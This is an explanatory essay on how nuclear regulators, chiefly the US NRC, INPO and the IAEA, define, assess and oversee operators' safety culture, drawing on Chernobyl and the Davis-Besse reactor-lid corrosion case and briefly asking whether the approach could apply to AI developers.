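# How nuclear regulators oversee operators' safety culture, and whether the approach could work for AI developers

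## Where the idea of nuclear safety culture came from and who oversees it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and behaviours that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it competes with output, cost or schedule. At a nuclear plant, it affects whether a technician who sees an odd reading stops work to ask about it, and whether managers will keep a reactor shut for another week to find the source of a leak. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, coined the term in 1986 to explain part of what had gone wrong at Chernobyl. It has since spread to aviation, health care and other hazardous work.

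### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident led to two inquiries, which both examined causes well beyond the stuck valve.

One inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors. Its main conclusion was that the principal deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems" (quoted in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*). The other was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which told the industry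 to dramatically change its attitudes towards safety and regulation. The commissioners wanted strict government standards, but they thought a company could meet every government requirement and still not be safe, so they also asked the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

Neither inquiry used the words "safety culture", which came seven years later. On 26 April 1986, a test at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ended in a runaway reaction that destroyed the reactor. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on operators who had broken the rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the IAEA, found this account plausible and based its first report on it. In that report, INSAG argued that formal procedures were not enough and that plants also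 had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture".

Much of the Soviet account turned out to be wrong or incomplete. After two Soviet committees re-examined the evidence, INSAG revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and put far more of the blame on the reactor's design. Steam bubbles in the cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction, which then made more steam. The emergency control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons, so rods dropping from their highest position at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. INSAG thought it likely that the operators' attempt to shut the reactor down finally destroyed it.

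Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, the Soviet experts had cited a ban on running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such ban had existed. The equipment that calculated one vital safety margin stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. But INSAG did not clear the operators, who changed the test on the spot and carried on at 200 megawatts when they could not bring the reactor up to the power level the test called for.

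In this revision, INSAG kept its diagnosis of poor safety culture but now found the fault in the Soviet design bureaus and regulators as much as in the control room. Many of the right requirements had existed on paper, but nobody had enforced them, and the regulator had no real independence.

A diagnosis that survives such a large change in the facts may be too flexible to be worth much, since investigators who already know that a plant has exploded will rarely have trouble finding bad attitudes there. But the IAEA report also contains an episode that is hard to describe as anything other than poor safety culture. In 1983, staff at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania with the same type of reactor, discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief engineering organization told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did, and the matter was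 apparently forgotten. The people responsible knew about the fault three years before the accident but weren't in the habit of treating such a discovery as urgent.

According to the book chapter *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, the literature on the accident rarely reflects the corrected account, and large organisations, including the NRC, had finished their own analyses before that account appeared. Readers will therefore still find the accident blamed on reckless operators, which reflects a much narrower idea of safety culture than the one INSAG ended up with.

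### Who oversees the operators

The company licensed to run a plant (the licensee) is responsible for its safety. Other bodies oversee the licensee, and some can make it do much more than others can. In an IAEA publication on institutions, INSAG later described nuclear safety as depending on a strong licensee, a strong regulator and a strong set of stakeholders, so that one can fail without the whole system failing.

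The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issues licences, writes binding rules and sends inspectors into plants. As a plant's record worsens, the NRC steps up its response, starting with extra inspections and meetings with management. Morrow and colleagues note that it can go as far as ordering the plant to shut down. The NRC also regulates fuel factories and many hospitals and industrial firms that use radioactive material.

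The NRC has much weaker powers over culture itself. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out what the commissioners expect of everyone they regulate, but it also explains that nobody can enforce a policy statement against a licensee. The NRC can punish a company for failing to repair a pump, but not for having a culture in which pumps go unrepaired, unless that culture also leads to a breach of some rule.

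American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to the President's Commission, and they pay for it. It is a private body with no legal powers, so it cannot fine a plant or take away its licence. It sets standards above the legal minimum, sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to judge plants against them, and tracks figures such as human error rates and unplanned losses of output. Any influence it has comes from the operators' interest in one another's conduct, because an accident at one company's plant would damage them all.

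The IAEA is an intergovernmental agency that publishes safety standards, trains people and sends review teams to countries that ask for them. Its *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) describes the agency's safety culture work as support for member states' own efforts. That description is accurate, since the IAEA cannot order a plant to change anything. In his foreword to the 1992 Chernobyl report, the agency's Director General conceded that international help could achieve only "a fraction of what has to be done at the national level".

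INSAG first tried to define safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), where it wrote that a regulator also needs an effective safety culture among its own staff. The Soviet case shows why. The Soviet regulator approved a design that broke the country's own standards, which left it in no position to teach anyone else to pay attention to safety.

### What an organisation's culture consists of

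Nuclear specialists most often use the account of culture developed by Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also worked with INPO. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), a paper for an IAEA meeting, defines culture as what a group has learned over its history in solving the problems of surviving in the outside world and holding together internally. Founders and early leaders impose their own ideas of how to work. If the group does well, its members come to see those ideas as the right way to behave rather than as choices.

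Schein separates three levels of culture by how easily an outsider can see them. Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the layout of the building, how people address each other and how a shift meeting is run. Espoused values are what the organisation says it believes, in its strategies, goals and slogans. Basic assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they seldom put them into words. Schein sees these assumptions as the core of the culture and argues that they drive daily behaviour.

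The levels can contradict each other. Schein's example is American companies that say they value teamwork but pay everyone individually. In one such firm, groups went through the motions of reaching a consensus, but their decisions did not last. The effective managers later made separate deals with each colleague they depended on. Teamwork was the espoused value, but the working assumption was that only individuals can be accountable for results.

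At a nuclear plant, an inspector can watch a shift handover and read a policy that puts safety before production. But after fifteen uneventful years, the operators might have come to assume that a certain alarm is always false. No document would record this assumption, no one would think to mention it, and it might not show in their behaviour until the alarm was real. On Schein's account, the uneventful years are part of the problem, because success turns a way of working into an assumption.

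Branch and Olson (2011) write in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, a study for the NRC, that observers cannot readily see some of the most powerful parts of a culture, and staff cannot reliably report them. Assessing a plant therefore takes more than watching people and asking them direct questions.

Schein's own method is the group interview, in which members of an organisation work out together why they do what they do. He describes a consultant, Steve Simon, who asks groups of unionised workers to name the important rules of their job, then whether it is ever acceptable to break them, and then why. The last question uncovers the underlying assumption. In New York, some workers took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they could not see. A regulator would find this method harder to use,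 because workers who may tell a consultant when they break the rules have good reason not to tell an official who can penalise their employer for it.

Schein doubts that one can attribute a single set of safety assumptions to a whole organisation. A plant may have several cultures, which lists of good attitudes tend to hide. Executives attend mainly to money, engineers want to design human error out of the system, and operators want enough people and training to cope with surprises. Schein describes an electricity company that had cut a two-person job to one. A crew member thought the company might be right that one person could do the job, but not as safely. Both the company and the crew member could sincerely say that they put safety first.

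### Culture, climate and written systems

Safety climate is easy to confuse with safety culture, mostly because it is easier to examine. It is how employees perceive safety at a given moment, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Schein places climate among the artefacts, at the surface of culture. In his view, most surveys that claim to measure culture capture only selected elements of it, chiefly how employees feel about their organisation. A survey can still help reveal a problem, even if it doesn't identify the cause. But it may miss complacency, because complacent employees may sincerely report that all is well.

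A safety management system consists of formal elements such as written procedures, assigned responsibilities, audits, training records, and a process for logging and fixing faults. An inspector can check these against a standard. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US aviation regulator, argues that such a system works only if the culture behind it is sound. INSAG made much the same point in 1991, writing that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically.

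The standard American example is Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that boric acid leaking from the reactor's cooling water had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. Branch and Olson take the case to suggest that a licensee can have the standard safety management systems in place and still drift to the point of potential failure through complacency, narrow thinking and short-sighted decisions. The NRC reached a similar conclusion and by 2006 had added safety culture to its routine oversight of reactors.

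Official usage separates culture from system less sharply than Schein does. INSAG counted both the framework that managers build and the way staff at all levels respond to it as parts of safety culture. This broader definition has a practical advantage for an overseer, who can inspect at least the framework.

### Judging and changing a culture from outside

Since Chernobyl, nuclear regulators have worked on the question of whether an outside authority can judge and improve an operator's safety culture, which consists of attitudes and habits. Any government that wanted to oversee the safety culture of companies building the most capable AI systems would face the same question.

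In the IAEA's 1991 report, INSAG accepted that personal dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, but held that they lead naturally to tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test for the underlying attitudes. It expected organisations to respond to any general description of a good culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long series of specific questions, meant as an aid to self-examination and not as a yes/no checklist. Judging culture by its signs could fail because a company that knows which signs the assessor looks for can produce them without having the attitudes.

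Schein is more doubtful. He thinks the factors on the usual safety culture lists are too general to help people at work, and concludes that "there is no ideal safety culture" against which to judge a plant. If he is right, an inspector with a list of good traits may measure how closely a plant matches the list and miss the local assumption that will cause an accident. But a regulator has to treat dozens of plants alike and defend its judgements to all of them, and it is hard to see how it could do that without a common list.

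Changing a culture looks harder still. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, argue that if all members of an organisation create its culture together, as Schein holds, then managers who try to change it quickly are likely to fail. Branch and Olson cite estimates that 50 to 75 per cent of planned organisational changes fail, and that attempts to change culture fail more often, though they warn that few rigorous assessments exist. The people making these attempts work inside the organisation and have the power to hire and promote, which a regulator lacks.

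In his paper, Schein advises executives, designers and operators to start with the particular risks that worry them most, rather than with culture, and to work together on changing how they do the tasks involved. If the new behaviour works, it becomes habit, and in time the habit becomes part of the culture. This suggests that a regulator, which cannot order people to change their assumptions, might still influence culture by requiring them to fix a particular problem and checking later whether the fix has lasted.

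## What counts as a safety culture: definitions and lists of traits

Nuclear bodies have tried to describe an ideal safety culture despite Schein's doubts about the idea. The three definitions that matter most for American plants are INSAG's (1991), INPO's (2004) and the NRC's (2011). They have a lot in common but differ on how far safety must take priority when it conflicts with something else.

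### Three definitions

In its 1991 report for the IAEA, INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that, as "an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". Although safety is the overriding priority, the attention each problem gets should match its significance, so a trivial fault can wait. INSAG counts structures as well as attitudes, so a plant with conscientious engineers but too few of them falls short.

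INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) leaves out the part about significance. It defines safety culture as an organisation's "values and behaviors", modelled by its leaders and internalised by its members, that "serve to make nuclear safety the overriding priority". Taken literally, this would rule out running any reactor, because operation always carries some risk. INPO avoids that conclusion by calling safety, production and cost control "quite complementary" for a plant that takes the long view. That is plausible over twenty years, because a plant wrecked by an accident cannot sell electricity. It is less help to a manager deciding this month whether to shut down a reactor to look for a possible crack.

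The NRC defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from a shared commitment by leaders and staff to "emphasize safety over competing goals", so as to protect people and the environment. Emphasising safety is weaker than letting it override everything else, but the NRC acknowledges that other goals compete with safety, and names production, schedule and cost as the usual ones.

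The NRC's wording is probably looser partly because the NRC regulates a wide range of organisations. A hospital that put radiation safety above everything else would never give radiotherapy. The NRC's staff had begun with an adapted version of INSAG's definition, but the commissioners adopted one that licensees and others had agreed on at a workshop. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) uses the NRC's definition but adds that for commercial nuclear power, safety "remains the overriding priority". The IAEA kept the same phrase in its 2016 definition.

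All three definitions describe a good culture rather than culture in general. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a broader definition, reproduced in Branch and Olson: whatever ideas and beliefs an organisation's members share about risk, accidents and ill health. A factory where everyone thought accidents were bad luck would have a safety culture by the British definition but not by the NRC's. The NRC's training text for inspectors, *Safety Culture in the ROP*, acknowledges that the nuclear industry uses the term "in the normative way", as a requirement. Strictly, this makes "weak safety culture" an odd phrase, though the phrase is common in the field.

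Industries outside nuclear power have not agreed on a definition either. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, gives rival definitions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition or model exists.

### From eight traits to ten

This definition is too general to give a plant manager much guidance, so the NRC added a list of traits. It defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasizes safety, particularly when goals conflict.

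The NRC's staff presented a first draft at a public workshop in February 2009. They had based it partly on thirteen components of safety culture that the agency already used to oversee reactors, and it was much more detailed than the final list. At a second workshop in February 2010, the NRC assembled a panel of reactor operators, fuel manufacturers, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, INPO, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and members of the public. The panel agreed on the definition and on eight broad traits.

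INPO then compared the eight traits with the results of its own safety culture survey. Researchers usually analyse such surveys by looking for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and the NRC concluded that the groups in INPO's data supported the traits. The survey therefore mainly checked a list that the workshop panel had already written.

INPO's survey also helped to produce a ninth trait. The NRC's staff thought the list needed something about complacency. Some months later, the survey results showed strong support among plant personnel for a trait called "questioning attitude", which the staff thought could fill the gap. The NRC asked the public about adding it and got mixed answers, but the commissioners included it in the final statement. The trait now applies to every licensee, including hospitals, although the survey evidence came from nuclear plants.

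The nine traits were therefore partly negotiated by the people who would have to apply them. This made them easier to accept, but it is not evidence that they prevent accidents. In the same year as the policy statement, Branch and Olson thought researchers still had considerable work to do to find out how the traits affect safety. The NRC cautioned that the list was incomplete and had not been developed for inspections.

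By this time plants had to deal with several vocabularies for safety culture. The NRC's reactor inspectors used "components" and "aspects", INPO used "principles" and "attributes", and the policy statement had added "traits". INPO thought this confused plants about what made a culture healthy. At the industry's request, the NRC held four more public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 and published the result in March 2014 as *Safety Culture Common Language*.

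At the first of these workshops, panellists grouped the existing terms and examples under the nine traits and added decision-making as a tenth. At the second, they divided the ten traits into 40 attributes, and at the last two they wrote examples of each. INPO had already issued the same ten traits in December 2012.

INPO had already covered the tenth trait in 2004, when one of its eight principles was about making decisions that put safety first. Another of those principles, that nuclear technology is "special and unique", became a single attribute of the questioning attitude trait in 2012. The same ideas can evidently be divided in several ways, and the number ten has no special standing. Even so, according to the NRC's *Outreach and Education Materials*, the IAEA based the harmonised international framework it published in June 2020 on the NRC's traits.

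The table below gives all ten traits. The policy statement contains the first nine, and the examples come from the common language.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show in what they decide and do that they are committed to safety | Managers reward people who raise safety problems |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff find problems promptly, evaluate them fully and fix them as fast as their importance requires | Workers report near misses as well as failures |
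| Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety | Workers raise their concerns at the briefing before a job starts |
| Work processes | The organisation plans and controls work so that the plant stays safe | Planners settle in advance when a crew must abandon a job |
| Continuous learning | The organisation looks for chances to learn about safety and uses them | Staff study faults at other plants as things that could happen at their own |
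| Environment for raising concerns | People can raise concerns without fear of retaliation or harassment | A worker can take a concern to someone outside the chain of command |
| Effective safety communication | Communications keep their focus on safety | Leaders promptly explain the reasons for their decisions |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organisation | Managers settle disputes by fair and objective methods |
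| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions | Workers stop when they are unsure what they are facing |
| Decision-making | Decisions that affect safety are systematic, rigorous and thorough | Staff show that an action is safe before going ahead |

The example for decision-making is probably the most demanding in the table, because the common language asks staff to stop unless someone can show that continuing is safe. Under production pressure, it is natural to carry on until someone shows that there is a danger.

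### Davis-Besse, 2002

The damage to the reactor lid at Davis-Besse led INPO to write its 2004 principles and the NRC to pay closer attention to culture, so Davis-Besse is the obvious case for testing the list.

Plants of this type dissolve boric acid in the cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. The control rods enter the reactor vessel through nozzles in its lid. These are tubes made of a nickel alloy that can crack in service. Water escaping through a crack turns to steam and leaves boric acid on the lid. In solution, the acid can corrode about four inches of steel a year, and a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly can supply enough acid to do this. Neither the industry nor the NRC saw the deposits as a serious danger, because dry boric acid crystals do little harm to steel.

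The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, reconstructs what happened. The plant shut down for refuelling that February, and workers began repairing a cracked nozzle. When they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped to one side, which would have been impossible with solid steel around it. They cleared away the deposits and found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches. It went through more than six and a half inches of steel, down to a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining was there to resist corrosion, not to hold in the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the emergency systems would have had to take over.

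Staff had been seeing signs of trouble for years. In 1996 and 1998 they recorded rust-coloured boric acid on the lid and attributed it to old leaks from the joints above. But by then those joints were leaking little or not at all, while the deposits kept growing. The colour should also have suggested that steel was corroding. In 1999, Nuclear Engineering International reported, staff had to clean the air coolers inside the reactor building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. They thought the reddish tint of what they cleaned off came from the coolers.

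Boric acid and iron oxide also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors that were meant to detect cooling-water leaks. Between 1998 and 2002, these monitors went out of service hundreds of times. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, moved their air intakes, installed extra filters in the building and asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors failed. These steps kept the plant running but did not stop the leak. FirstEnergy later conceded that its staff had recognised each sign but saw "no collective significance" in them.

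The company also had a specific warning. In early 2001, another American plant, Oconee, found cracks running around its nozzles, which are more dangerous than lengthwise cracks because they can make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. It said this would limit the radiation dose to workers, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

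The NRC began drafting an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then supplied more information, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002 with some extra precautions. Some of what FirstEnergy had told the NRC was false. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running. Prosecutors won convictions against two employees, who both appealed, and a jury acquitted a third.

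### Matching the facts to the traits

The NRC's task force listed ten performance problems at the plant, and most of them fit the traits in the policy statement. The task force did not word them to fit, because it wrote the list almost nine years before the statement.

The evidence is strongest for problem identification and resolution. Staff at Davis-Besse identified problems reasonably often but fixed the symptoms rather than the causes. In 1992 they found a leaking joint in the reactor lid's vent line, at one of the steam generators, and left it for about a year because they expected negligible corrosion. An NRC inspector recalled that the leak ate more than an inch into the metal. The evidence for continuous learning is nearly as clear. In 1998, boric acid badly corroded a valve at the plant, but the plant failed to apply the lesson elsewhere, and some managers and staff did not know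 that reactor lids had corroded at other plants.

On work processes, the task force found that the plant's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion gave inadequate guidance and that staff did not follow its procedures. Staff treated cleaning the lid as decontamination rather than as safety work, and the shutdown schedule influenced how much of it they cleaned. On leadership, the task force criticised managers for being too little involved in important safety work and for overloading the engineers.

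It also found that managers lacked a questioning attitude, and FirstEnergy's own account supports this. The company said staff knew that nozzles would eventually crack, but expected it to happen at other plants first because theirs was relatively new. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC replied that the real attitude had been that cracking "can't happen".

There is less evidence on the other four traits in the policy statement. The false statements to the NRC are a failure of personal accountability and also of safety communication, which in the common language includes being candid with regulators. But only a small number of people seem to have made them, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of the workforce behaved. The task force found weaknesses in the programme for reporting concerns, which is relevant to the environment for raising concerns but doesn't establish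 that anyone kept quiet out of fear. None of the ten problems concerns trust or respect, so none clearly matches the fourth trait, a respectful work environment.

The decision to put off the inspection best fits the tenth trait, which isn't in the policy statement. After the NRC named a date, FirstEnergy tried to persuade it that the reactor could safely run past that date. The conservative course would have been to treat the lack of a proper inspection as a reason to shut the reactor down. It is hard to say how much the trait's absence from the policy statement matters, since the decision could also fit under leadership or questioning attitude.

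### Objections to the concept

A common complaint about safety culture is that an investigator can read the traits back into any accident. Investigators can always find someone who might have asked another question and a manager who might have been more involved. Davis-Besse is also a poor test of the traits, because INPO and the NRC drew up their lists with it in mind. INPO wrote that its principles had a strong basis in plant events, so one would expect them to fit the most prominent event of the time.

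FirstEnergy's explanations show how easily culture can be added to an account of a technical failure. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, which the company's Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein presented to the NRC in May 2002, gave the cause as inadequate inspection of the lid. According to the NRC's training text, the company also identified safety culture as a root cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor culture may explain why the inspections were inadequate. But almost any technical failure can be explained this way, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

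However, staff recorded the rust-coloured deposits and clogged filters before anyone knew about the hole. A reviewer who read those records in 2000 could have concluded, without hindsight, that the plant was fixing only symptoms and not causes. One of the traits also did not match the facts, which suggests that the list cannot be made to fit every case.

Comparing plants is a better test than looking at a single accident. By the end of November 2001, operators of every other reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracked nozzles, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that none of those plants seemed to be heading for damage like that at Davis-Besse. Something besides the alloy must explain the difference. It may have been the culture at Davis-Besse, the timing of the inspections or the size of the leak.

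The plant's later history is just as ambiguous. In 2010, during an inspection required by the NRC, staff at Davis-Besse again found cracked nozzles and caught them before they did serious damage. By then the NRC was satisfied that the company had dealt with its organisational problems, so an improved culture may have helped, but the inspection requirement would explain the result about as well.

Another objection is that a plant might run safely with a culture that does not match the list. Branch and Olson compared the lists of five bodies and found that all of them stress leadership and personal accountability or involvement, and most include learning and trust. The lists otherwise vary, and the British one has only four dimensions, one of which is a competent workforce. The traits can also conflict. Under the common language, workers should both follow procedures and challenge assumptions,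 but one safe plant might rely mostly on discipline and another mostly on argument. Branch and Olson noted that researchers had only recently begun to study how the traits relate to one another and which of them matter most.

The NRC anticipated some of this by telling organisations to foster the traits as they apply to their own circumstances. This is sensible advice for a list that covers both a reactor and a clinic that treats patients with radioactive material. But if the right mix of traits depends on the plant, an outsider can't conclude much from one missing trait alone.

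A deeper objection is that the lists treat culture as something managers put in place. Branch and Olson trace this idea to the late 1970s and 1980s, when writers on organisations began to describe culture as a competitive asset to be managed rather than something that develops naturally within a group. INPO's 2004 document contains both views. It uses Schein's account of culture as the sum of what a group has learned, then defines safety culture as values that leaders model and members internalise. Leadership has eight of the 40 attributes in the common language, twice as many as any other trait.

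If culture does grow out of relationships, managers will struggle to repair it one trait at a time. Branch and Olson report that trust, accountability, respect and fairness tend to rise and fall together in an organisation. A plant that scores badly on respect may therefore have a wider problem that training in respect alone won't fix.

There is still a fairly strong case for concentrating on managers, because they set budgets and schedules even if they can't dictate beliefs. At Davis-Besse, a staff member told the task force that the plant allowed only limited time in each shutdown for replacing leaking gaskets, so workers replaced a few each time and left the rest. Managers could have given them more time without needing a theory of culture.

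A list of traits for operators can also draw attention away from everyone else. The task force gave three reasons why nobody had prevented the damage, and only one of them concerned Davis-Besse alone. The NRC and the industry agreed in 1993 that inspections would reveal a leak before it did serious harm, then failed to follow up evidence to the contrary. In the spring of 2000, the NRC's own senior inspector at the plant learned of the boric acid on the lid, but he neither told his supervisor nor looked into it. INSAG partly answers this objection by insisting that regulators need a safety culture too, although someone other than the regulator would have to check that they have one.

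The NRC claims less for its traits than some critics suppose. In its policy statement, it commits that it "will not monitor or trend values" and leaves that to each organisation. It can track performance, and it treats poor performance as a possible sign of trouble in the culture. Officials therefore do not have to judge what people believe, but the NRC will usually learn about a bad assumption only after someone has acted on it.

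## Why the US regulator wrote a policy statement and not a rule

The NRC had decided to judge plants by their performance long before it promised not to monitor values. In 1998 the commissioners considered having inspectors assess plant managers' competence directly. They chose instead to infer it from the results of ordinary inspections, and they stopped funding work on a systematic way of doing so. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes this history in its review of Davis-Besse for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

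### The choice of 2004

GAO thought Davis-Besse had exposed the weakness of this approach. While acid was eating through the reactor lid, the NRC rated the plant's owner a good performer, and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. GAO therefore wanted the NRC to develop a way to assess licensees' safety culture that would give early warning of a decline. GAO had asked for something similar in 1997, a compulsory assessment of managers as part of inspections.

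After Davis-Besse, the NRC told its inspectors to review all of a plant's own problem reports and to look back five years for recurring faults. In GAO's view, this still measured only the results of managers' commitment to safety, so a decline might stay hidden until the plant clearly broke a rule.

The NRC (2004) rejected GAO's recommendation in a letter that May. It wrote that the commissioners had decided against routine inspections of safety culture because evaluating culture is subjective, and that direct involvement in culture "crosses over to a management function". GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to watch for trends, not to tell companies how to organise themselves.

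In July 2004, the NRC's staff gave the commissioners eleven options in a paper known as SECY-04-0111. On 30 August, the commissioners rejected seven of them (Vietti-Cook (2004), in *Staff Requirements*). *Staff Requirements* lists these only by number and letter, but according to a later staff review, they included a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection devoted to it (McKenna (2023), in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*).

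The commissioners approved cheaper and less direct measures. The staff could publish draft guidance on helping workers to raise concerns and keep following what INPO and foreign regulators were doing. The main change was to the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting and grading operating reactors. Inspectors already looked for common causes behind a plant's failures, and the commissioners wanted them to consider safety culture more fully when they did. If a plant's grades fell far enough, the staff would also have to decide whether the plant's safety culture needed a separate evaluation.

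The commissioners also told the staff not to survey licensees' employees. Inspectors were to rely on their own observations and on information the NRC already had. The ban ruled out one of the few ways to learn what workers think before something goes wrong, and Vietti-Cook gives no reason for it. The commissioners suggested that the staff consider calling the subject "safety management" instead of "safety culture".

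Even this limited programme divided the commissioners. The agency's senior official presented a plan to complete it by January 2007 and reported that senators were encouraging the work (Reyes, 2005, *Status of Safety Culture Initiatives and Schedule for Near-Term Deliverables*). Three commissioners approved the plan and two opposed it (NRC voting record on that paper, 2005). Nils Diaz, the chairman, voted against it and thought parts of it would make reactor oversight less predictable and needlessly subjective. Edward McGaffigan, the other opponent, pointed out that the NRC had created the Reactor Oversight Process specifically to replace a more subjective grading scheme. Jeffrey Merrifield, who approved the plan, complained that he had never intended a project lasting several years. The changes took effect in 2006.

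### Drafting the statement

In February 2008, the commissioners told the staff to write a broader policy that would cover security and apply to every kind of licensee. The NRC had tightened security at nuclear sites after the terrorist attacks of 2001, and had then found guards asleep on shift at a power plant. The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, according to James Boyd of the California Energy Commission (Boyd, in *Safety Culture Policy Statement (Safety & Security) Comments*). Control room operators had been found asleep there in 1987.

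The policy statement was already a familiar tool for the NRC. It had issued one in 1989, after the first episode at Peach Bottom, setting out how it expected operators to behave. It issued another in 1996, on workers' freedom to raise concerns, after retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The second episode at Peach Bottom gives some reason to doubt how well such statements work, though it involved guards rather than operators and came twenty years after the first.

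After the first workshop, the NRC published a draft in November 2009. It published a revised version in September 2010, following the workshop that settled the definition and most of the traits. The two drafts drew 76 comments. Many commenters simply agreed with the text, and some thought the word "security" in the definition would confuse users of radioactive materials. The NRC removed the word and explained separately that the policy also covered security.

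Other commenters asked how the NRC planned to "enforce" the statement. One called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad standards of performance. The NRC staff thought such critics had misunderstood or disregarded what a policy statement was.

The commissioners approved the text in March 2011 but weakened it slightly (Vietti-Cook, 2011, *Staff Requirements*). The staff's draft said the Commission expected that organisations "will" take the necessary steps to promote a good safety culture, and the commissioners changed "will" to "should". They also added the promise not to monitor values or track trends in them, and barred the staff from going beyond communication and education without specific approval. A year later, all five commissioners approved a plan for putting the statement into practice (NRC, 2012, *Implementation Plan for the Safety Culture Policy Statement*).

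The statement took effect on 14 June 2011. It covers everyone who holds or applies for an NRC licence, permit or similar approval, along with vendors and suppliers of safety-related parts. The NRC expects each of them to establish and maintain a positive safety culture, in proportion to the risks of its work and the complexity of its organisation.

The expectation applies to organisations that oversee nuclear work as well as those that perform it, which would include the NRC. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, thought the agency fell short of its own safety culture traits (Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*). He obtained a report on focus groups at its Texas office, in which some staff said that managers had passed their confidential complaints to the supervisors concerned.

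The statement is not enforceable because, under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, a policy statement is not a regulation. It guides the NRC's own staff, but the NRC cannot require the Agreement States to adopt it. These states themselves license and inspect many users of radioactive material, and an industry representative said they oversee more than 85 per cent of all licensees.

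The NRC said it chose a policy statement because that was the more effective way to engage the people it regulates, and it left open the possibility of a rule later. Avoiding work does not seem to have been the main reason, since the NRC asked for public comment twice and held several public meetings.

### The argument over a rule

The commissioners heard most of the arguments from witnesses at a public meeting in January 2011, transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). Billie Garde, a lawyer who represents nuclear workers, supported almost everything in the draft but thought it should be a regulation. The three other members of her panel preferred a policy statement.

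One of them, Ed Maher, was president of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety. He argued that nobody can change a culture "by decree or by law", and that people absorb it gradually, so each organisation should move at its own pace. This is plausible for attitudes, but a rule could instead require actions, such as making a licensee assess its culture at fixed intervals, report the results and act on them. Boyd wanted binding requirements of roughly this sort, including a culture assessment whenever a plant applied to run for another twenty years.

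The industry had just shown that it could specify such actions. Tom Houghton of the Nuclear Energy Institute told the meeting that the companies' chief nuclear officers had approved a common procedure for all nuclear stations, to begin by October 2011. At each station, a panel of supervisors would collect evidence such as workers' complaints, trends in equipment problems and the NRC's findings, and tell the site's leaders what the evidence suggested about the safety culture. Since the companies could commit one another to this procedure, the NRC could probably have made it compulsory. But a rule could not make the supervisors candid, and they might be less candid if the NRC could use their conclusions against the company.

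The problem of subjective judgement is harder to answer. Commissioner George Apostolakis asked what a questioning attitude was, and whether asking a colleague what had happened would count. Houghton replied that it meant continuing to ask why until you reach the root cause, for instance when filters need cleaning more often than usual. That answer fits what went wrong at Davis-Besse well, but a company facing a fine could reasonably ask how it was supposed to know beforehand how much questioning was enough.

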